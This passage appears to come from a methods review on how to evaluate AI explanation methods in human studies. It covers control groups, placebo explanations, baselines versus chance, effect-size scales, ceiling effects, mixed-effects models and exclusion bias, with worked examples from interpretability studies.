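|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

Here the researchers used an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. An ordinary test that finds no difference cannot show this. The errors of the placebo group and the group with no explanations were equivalent to within half a year. Satisfaction with the computer's help was equivalent for placebos and useful explanations to within half a point on a seven-point scale, despite the difference in what people had learned.

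The choice of control affected the main conclusion. Useful explanations reduced the average error significantly compared with placebos (by 0.53 years), but not compared with no explanations (by 0.35 years, p = 0.07). On a second measure, participants given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either control group. In both studies, the placebo group did slightly worse on the test than people who had read nothing, so a comparison with placebos alone would have made useful explanations look more effective.

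A placebo control is more important when the outcome is a rating or a person's confidence, which may rise simply because there is something to read. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in language models judging an electricity forecast. Explanations did not make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks, but did make them more confident. A placebo control indicated that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. These results do not show whether people would react the same way.

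### When simple examples do as well

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, compared two elaborate explanation methods with a simple one. They created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", whose legs are in different positions. They then made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and trained a network to tell the two apart. Because they controlled every picture, they could change one attribute at a time and measure how much the network relied on it.

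One group saw the simple explanation, a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from those the network was very certain showed Peeky to those it was very certain showed Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, which were series of pictures that gradually changed to push the network from one answer towards the other. A third saw concepts, which were rows of pictures with highlighted regions that corresponded to patterns inside the network. All three groups saw the same number of pictures. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

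| | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures. The counterfactuals helped people notice leg position and colour, but also led more people to think the background mattered, because it changed very slightly along with everything else. The researchers had not originally planned these comparisons of single attributes, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

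Showing people concepts made them less accurate than random guessing. They were right only a third of the time, while guessing would have been right half of the time. Many expected the method to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and were confused when it marked the whole animal.

Every group in the study saw some of the network's behaviour. A group that saw none would probably have scored above 50%, because everyone had learned in a tutorial that leg position distinguishes the two animals. Someone who marked leg position as relevant for that reason and guessed the other four attributes would be right 60% of the time on average. People therefore probably gained about 20 percentage points from the sorted pictures, rather than the 30 implied by a 50% baseline.

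The opposite problem arises when researchers compare a new method only with other explanation methods. In Geng and colleagues' otter and beaver task, people made significantly better predictions with the researchers' new method than with two older ones. But the older methods were no better than no explanation, and the new method's 9-point lead over the no-explanation group was not significant.

### One condition per person or several

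An experimenter can assign each person to a single condition (a between-participants design) or have the same people complete several (a within-participants design). *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) recommends including a no-explanation control and accepts either design.

Testing the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability between groups, which makes small gains easier to detect. In an experiment that Kenny and colleagues describe, on teaching people about blood alcohol levels, accuracy was 59.0% without explanations and 63.6% with the best kind. If the true gain were 5 points and individual scores varied as much as in the wolf task of Geng and colleagues, an experimenter would need about 225 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of a significant result. If everyone did both conditions and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, about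 113 people in total would be enough. By the same calculation, an experimenter with separate groups of 30, like those in the study by Colin and colleagues, could reliably detect only gains of about 14 points or more.

When a study tests the same people in both conditions, the first condition can affect the second. People improve with practice or get tired, and they can't forget an explanation once they have seen it. For this reason, Colin and colleagues criticised Hase and Bansal's study for always putting the no-explanation condition first. In their own study, they tested each person in only one condition.

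Reversing the order of the conditions for half of the participants balances the effects of practice and tiredness. This works well if each condition tests different units of a network, because learning what one unit responds to reveals little about another. But if both conditions concern the same rule, someone who has learned from a heatmap that a network relies on snow will still know it in the no-explanation condition, which raises the baseline and hides part of the gain from the explanation.

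Another control is a group that takes the test twice without explanations. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 70% when participants see an explanation before the second test, and from 60% to 66% when they don't. The explanation then accounts for only 4 of the 10 points.

Colin and colleagues note that testing each person in only one condition also lets researchers test new methods later and compare them with earlier results. Reusing an old baseline for this is risky. For the same two species of fox, people without explanations averaged 60% in Colin's study and 86% in a later study by Geng and colleagues. The later participants came from a different website and saw twice as many examples, and the photographs may have been easier. A method that added nothing in the second study could have seemed to add 26 points if it were compared with the baseline from the first.

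### Matching practice, pay and exclusions

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but differences in procedure can undo this, as the practice rules in the occlusion experiment may have done. Colin and colleagues avoided much of the problem by giving everyone the same practice session and quiz before assigning them to groups. People who could not use a heatmap dropped out before assignment, including those who would have joined a group that saw no more heatmaps. The later attention checks were also the same for every group. They asked about a photograph while the answer was still on the screen, so passing required attention but no understanding of heatmaps.

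Excluding people after they see the explanations is more troublesome. Sixt and colleagues collected 80 complete responses per group and then removed those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. This left 71 people who had seen sorted pictures, 62 who had seen counterfactuals and 59 who had seen concepts. The two elaborate methods therefore lost at least twice as many people as the sorted pictures, perhaps because they were harder to understand, which is part of what the study was meant to measure. If the excluded people would have scored 50%, including them would bring the averages for sorted pictures and counterfactuals to about 77% each, removing the counterfactuals' small lead.

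Differences in the interface and instructions also matter. In the chess study, most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. People without explanations could move sooner, and Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the interruption annoyed those who saw explanations. Geng and colleagues told participants that if they saw no explanation image, they were in the control group and should try their best. Some may have tried harder to compensate and others may have lost interest, so this could have raised or lowered the baseline.

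Equal pay is simple to arrange. Sixt and colleagues paid every group a bonus for each correct answer, which gives people without explanations a reason to keep trying. Time is harder to match because explanations take time to read. If everyone has the same limit, people with explanations have less time left for the task. If there is no limit, they spend longer looking at each example and may learn more from the example alone. A placebo of the same length makes reading times more similar, although people may skim it once they notice it contains nothing new.

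## Measuring what an explanation adds to the baseline

Even when researchers have a well-matched control group, the most tempting mistake is to test the score with explanations against 50%, rather than against the control group's score, and treat a significant result as evidence that the explanations helped.

### What a test against 50% shows

A binomial test calculates how likely a score would be if every answer were an independent guess. Each condition of the occlusion experiment produced 900 answers, so the average of pure guesses would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. In their abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues report 68% accuracy for people who saw feature visualizations, which is almost 11 standard errors above 50%. People who saw no reference images scored 60%, which is 6 standard errors above 50%. Both groups clearly did better than guessing, so the test can't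 show whether the visualizations helped.

The same thing happens outside AI research. *Flexibility in data interpretation* reports average scores of 74.0%, 69.1% and 63.3% on three tasks with two-choice questions about data. All three were significantly above the chance level of 50%, even though participants had received no explicit training for the hardest task. Someone who compared only the 74.0% with chance might have credited the training with all 24 points.

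Testing each group separately against 50% does not show whether the explanation helped. Suppose each group gives 200 answers, and people with an explanation get 58% right while people without one get 55% right. Only the first result is significantly above 50%, but the groups differ by 3 points with a standard error of about 5 points, so there is hardly any evidence that the explanation helped.

A score above 50% can still support a weaker claim. In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that studying single units did not seem "entirely misguided", since people did better than chance. People later beat chance on two of those networks without seeing any strongly activating reference images, so beating chance is weak support by itself. The original scores of about 80% are much better support because they are far above those later baselines.

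### An interval for the gain

The comparison that answers the question is between the explanation group and the no-explanation group. For the occlusion experiment, the abstract reports 68 ± 4% and 60 ± 3%, where ± means two standard errors. The standard errors are therefore about 2 and 1.5 points. The groups contained different people, so the standard error of the 8-point gain is:

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points

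An approximate 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or 3 to 13 points. Using the 67% from the body of the paper gives 2 to 12 points. The visualizations probably helped, but the data are consistent with either a trivial benefit or a fairly useful one.

The 7-point difference between the two groups is 2.8 times its standard error, even though their intervals, 67 ± 4% and 60 ± 3%, meet at 63%. Checking whether the intervals overlap is too strict a test because it would take chance errors in both groups at once to produce the whole gap.

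The interval of 3 to 13 points is still too narrow for a general claim about feature visualizations. It is calculated with the 50 people in each group as the sample, so it shows roughly how much the gain might change with other participants. It doesn't fully account for the choice of photographs, and it doesn't account at all for the 18 units being a small sample from a network with thousands.

Some of that variation cancels out because both groups judged the same units and photographs, so a unit that is easy for everyone raises both scores. Variation in the gain itself doesn't cancel. If the true gain differed between units with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of 18 units would add a standard error of 10 ÷ √18, or 2.4 points, and the interval would widen to about 1 to 15. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would start slightly below zero.

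The interval also doesn't account for any bias from the differences between the groups in practice, pay and exclusion rules. Testing more people would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove any such bias.

### Four scales for the same gain

Let *b* be the baseline accuracy without an explanation and *p* the accuracy with one. Researchers have expressed the gain on several scales, and the accuracy that counts as an equal gain at another baseline depends on the scale. The last column of the table shows that accuracy for a baseline of 90%.

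| Scale | Formula | From 60% to 68% | Equal gain from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | *p* − *b* | 8 points | 98% |
| Ratio | *p* ÷ *b* | 1.13 | 102% |
| Share of remaining room | (*p* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*) | 20% | 92% |
| Difference in log-odds | ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] − ln[*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] | 0.35 | 93% |

The difference between accuracy with and without explanations is the easiest measure to understand, since a gain of 8 points means eight more correct answers per hundred trials. But it counts a percentage point the same at any baseline, even though going from 90% to 98% removes four-fifths of the errors and going from 60% to 68% removes only one-fifth.

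Colin and colleagues used a ratio in their 2021 study of heatmaps. After each training session, they divided accuracy with an explanation by accuracy without one. They called the result Utility-*K*, where *K* is the number of training examples, and combined the results from the three sessions into an overall Utility score. The ratio assumes that a gain should grow in proportion to the baseline, which is hard to justify for accuracy. In the table, this would require an accuracy of 102%, which is impossible. The ratio also treats 0% as the starting point, although guessing gives 50% in a two-choice task.

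The **share of remaining room** is the share of baseline errors that the explanation removes. Normalized Simulatability Gain uses the same formula. One way to justify it is to suppose that people know some answers and guess the rest, with a 50% chance of guessing right. With a baseline of 60%, they know 20% of the answers and guess 80%. If an explanation teaches them a fifth of the answers they would have guessed, they know 36% and guess 64%, for a score of 36% + 32% = 68%. Errors fall from 40% to 32%, a reduction of one fifth, which equals the share of unknown answers that the explanation supplied. This reasoning assumes that the explanation never turns a correct answer into a wrong one and that a perfect score is possible.

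Measuring the effect in log-odds assumes that an explanation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor whatever the baseline. Going from 60% to 68% multiplies the odds by 1.42. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, lists odds ratios of 1.68, 3.47 and 6.71 as roughly equivalent to the conventional small, medium and large effects in psychology. By that standard, the effect in the occlusion experiment is below the value for a small effect.

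Psychophysicists often use *d*′ (d-prime), a measure similar to log-odds. In the model of noisy impressions from the dispute over adversarial images, *d*′ is the average advantage of the correct option divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In a two-choice task it equals √2 × *z*, where the share of a standard normal distribution below *z* equals the accuracy. An accuracy of 60% gives a *d*′ of 0.36 and 68% gives 0.66, a difference of 0.30.

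Under the model behind *d*′, subtracting the baseline can also understate how informative an explanation is. If people's assumptions and the explanation provide independent evidence, and people combine the two as well as possible, the square of the combined *d*′ is the sum of the squares of the separate *d*′ values. An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% (*d*′ = 0.36) to 68% (*d*′ = 0.66) would then have a *d*′ of √(0.66² − 0.36²), or about 0.56, which is enough for 65% accuracy by itself. People probably combine evidence less well than this, but the same explanation might still add 15 points for people who start at 50%.

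The choice of scale can change which of two gains looks larger. In the 2021 heatmap study, SmoothGrad raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 74.0% in the wolf task and from 75.2% to 85.0% in the leaf task. The gain is larger in the wolf task when measured as a difference (12.4 points against 9.8) or a ratio (1.20 against 1.13). But the heatmaps removed 40% of the errors in the leaf task and only 32% in the wolf task, and the gain in log-odds was also slightly larger in the leaf task (0.63 against 0.57). Reporting accuracy with and without the explanation, not just the gain, lets readers convert between scales.

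### Does the ranking of two networks reverse?

The scale also matters for the 2026 claim by Colin and colleagues that correcting for baselines reverses the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The 2023 comparison had ranked ResNet-50 higher, with 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues put ViT-B/32 27% above its baseline and ResNet-50 23% above, which are evidently percentage points. (The rounded scores give 26.4 for ViT-B/32.)

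| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Ratio | 1.38 | 1.49 |
| Share of remaining room | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Difference in *d*′ | 0.99 | 1.06 |

ViT-B/32 is ahead of ResNet-50 on every scale except the share of remaining room for improvement, where ResNet-50 is very slightly ahead. If the reference images supplied the missing answers on a fixed share of trials, they worked about equally well for both networks.

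Sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice of scale. The 2023 study tested 84 units per network, and scores in a pilot had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so each network's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The baselines have standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.2 points. Combining these errors gives ViT-B/32's 3.4-point advantage a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 9. Researchers would need about five times as much data to reliably detect a true advantage of that size.

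The original ranking was no more certain than the reversed one. Most differences between networks in the 2023 study were not significant, and by the same calculation ResNet-50's 3-point lead has a standard error of 2.3 points. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided to consider a difference of 10 points practically relevant, and both the original lead and the reversed one are well below that.

The scores and baselines also came from different people, whom different researchers recruited about three years apart. If the later participants were more careful, their baselines would be too high to compare fairly with the earlier scores. This would affect both networks, so it matters more for the size of each gain than for the comparison between the networks.

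The difference between the two baselines is fairly well established. It is 6.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 if all answers were independent and about 2 if people's true accuracy varied by 7 points. Colin and colleagues are therefore right that raw scores from this task can't be compared between networks, though their data don't show which of the two networks is easier to interpret.

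### Little room above a high baseline

A high baseline leaves little room for improvement, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without visualizations scored 83%. An explanation with the same effect in log-odds as in the occlusion experiment would have raised their accuracy to only about 87%. That gain is about half as large as in the occlusion experiment, and detecting it would take about 1.8 times as many answers.

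The ratio is especially misleading when the baseline *b* is high, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ *b*. In the leaf task of Colin and colleagues, where people without heatmaps scored between 70% and 79%, a method that let people predict every output correctly would have had a Utility of 1.33. Grad-CAM had a slightly higher Utility of 1.34 in the wolf task, although people using it predicted only 82.5% of outputs correctly.

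Dividing the gain by the remaining room for improvement solves this problem only if 100% accuracy is attainable. The highest average in the occlusion experiment was 73%, which the two experts reached with natural reference images. If that was close to the limit, crowdworkers who improved from 60% to 67% gained 7 of the 13 available points, which is about half rather than the 18% the formula gives. Nobody knows the true limit for this task, so both figures are uncertain.

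The share also becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 100%. At a baseline of 95%, a chance difference of 2 points changes the share by 40 percentage points. Changing the scale cannot recover information that is missing because the task was too easy, so it is better to change the test images.

### Why participants, units and images all matter

A simple binomial test treats every answer as independent. Singmann's introduction to mixed models defines observations as independent when the probability of each one stays the same whatever values the others take. Answers in these experiments don't meet that condition, because a person who has misunderstood the task will get many trials wrong, and a confusing unit or photograph will mislead many people.

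The published interval for the ViT-B/32 baseline, 51.3% to 55.9%, does not account for this dependence. If the standard deviation of people's true accuracy were 7 points, the interval would be about 50.6% to 56.6%. If it were 11 points, the interval would include 50%.

A mixed-effects model can account for several sources of variation at once. For a forced-choice task, a simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + participant + unit + image

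The variable "explanation" is 1 if the participant saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the gain in log-odds. The last three terms are random effects, which raise or lower the odds for each participant, unit and image. The model estimates how much each effect varies. Researchers can also let β₁ differ between units, in case explanations help with some units and not others.

Psycholinguists developed this approach because their participants and words are often crossed, meaning that each person sees many words and many people see each word. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) used simulations in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* to illustrate the approach's advantages over older methods, including ones that first average each person's answers. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) also recommends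 mixed-effects models over the usual analysis of variance (ANOVA).

ANOVA compares average scores directly, and with percentages it can produce intervals that extend past 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of an average of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%. The problem is minor for averages near the middle of the scale. Colin and colleagues used ANOVA in their 2021 heatmap study, where average accuracies were between 48% and 89%. A model based on log-odds would probably have led to similar conclusions.

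A pilot by Colin and colleagues shows why testing more units and images is often better than collecting more answers about the same ones. They measured 80 units of the DINOv2 network and found an average score of 0.556. They then simulated smaller experiments by sampling from the data. With one image per unit, collecting three answers instead of one reduced the standard deviation of the average from 0.038 to 0.028. Using ten images per unit, with one answer for each, reduced it to 0.008.

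The average scores of 60-unit samples had a standard deviation of only 0.006. This understates the uncertainty because the samples came from the same 80 units that defined the reference score, so their averages had little room to differ from it. The results for smaller samples imply a standard deviation of about 0.10 between units, which would give a standard error of about 0.013 for 60 new units. The advice to test many units still holds, but researchers need more of them than the simulation suggests.

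Published studies often account for only some of this variation. The error bars in the 2021 occlusion experiment reflect variation among participants, while those in the 2023 comparison come from resampling the units. Fel and colleagues used a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants and for the 19 classes they tested, but not for the 57 photographs. Every group saw the same photographs, so differences in photograph difficulty mostly cancel out of the gain. However, the model did not allow the benefit of visualizations to vary by class. If visualizations help much more with peacocks than with rulers, the standard error of 0.13 is too small for a claim about classes in general.

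A log-odds gain from a mixed-effects model is not quite comparable with one calculated from average accuracies. Suppose one unit has a baseline of 90% and another 30%, and an explanation adds 0.50 to the log-odds for both. Their accuracies rise to about 94% and 41%, and the average rises from 60% to 67.5%. The log-odds gain calculated from those averages is only 0.33. This discrepancy grows as units and people differ more.

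### Units on which people score below 50%

Averages can also hide where an explanation helped. If baseline accuracy is 80% on half of the units, because people's assumptions suit them, and 40% on the other half, because the same assumptions mislead people, the average baseline is 60%. Two explanation methods could both raise that average to 68%, and the averages wouldn't show which half each method helped with.

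| | Easy units | Misleading units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Method A | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| Method B | 80% | 56% | 68% |

Method A makes people better at what they could already do, while Method B corrects their mistakes. Someone looking for surprising behaviour in a network would much prefer Method B. On the misleading units, Method B raises accuracy from the 40% baseline to 56%, a gain of 16 points. A test that compared the 56% only with chance (50%) could miss this benefit because the two figures are close.

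Some low scores may be due to luck, however. If people were guessing on all 18 units of the occlusion experiment, with 50 answers per unit, about two units would score 40% or less. A mixed-effects model reduces this problem by moving noisy estimates towards the overall average. If units averaged 60% and their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, a unit with an observed score of 40% would get an estimate of about 46%, which is still below chance but closer to it.

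### Excluding only people who score below chance

Fel and colleagues removed 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. Removing such people biases the average upwards, because people who score equally far above chance by luck stay in. If everyone guesses, the bias is small. It would raise the average from 50% to about 50.5% on a test of 57 trials, like theirs, and to about 51.2% on a test of 18.

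Excluding low scorers can bias the result much more when the explanation itself caused the low scores. Suppose an explanation confuses 8 of 48 people, who score 32%, while the other 40 score 72%. The group averages about 65%, so if people without an explanation score 62%, the true gain is about 3 points. Excluding the 8 confused people raises the apparent gain to 10 points and hides the harm the explanation did. Excluding low scorers from the no-explanation group instead raises the baseline, which makes the explanation look less useful.

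Attention checks avoid most of this if they are the same for every group and don't depend on answers to the main trials. Researchers can also publish the excluded answers so that others can repeat the analysis with them. Zimmermann and colleagues did so in 2023, after 57,310 of their 133,310 recorded answers failed at least one quality check. Of those, 10,570 failed only because the person had taken part before.
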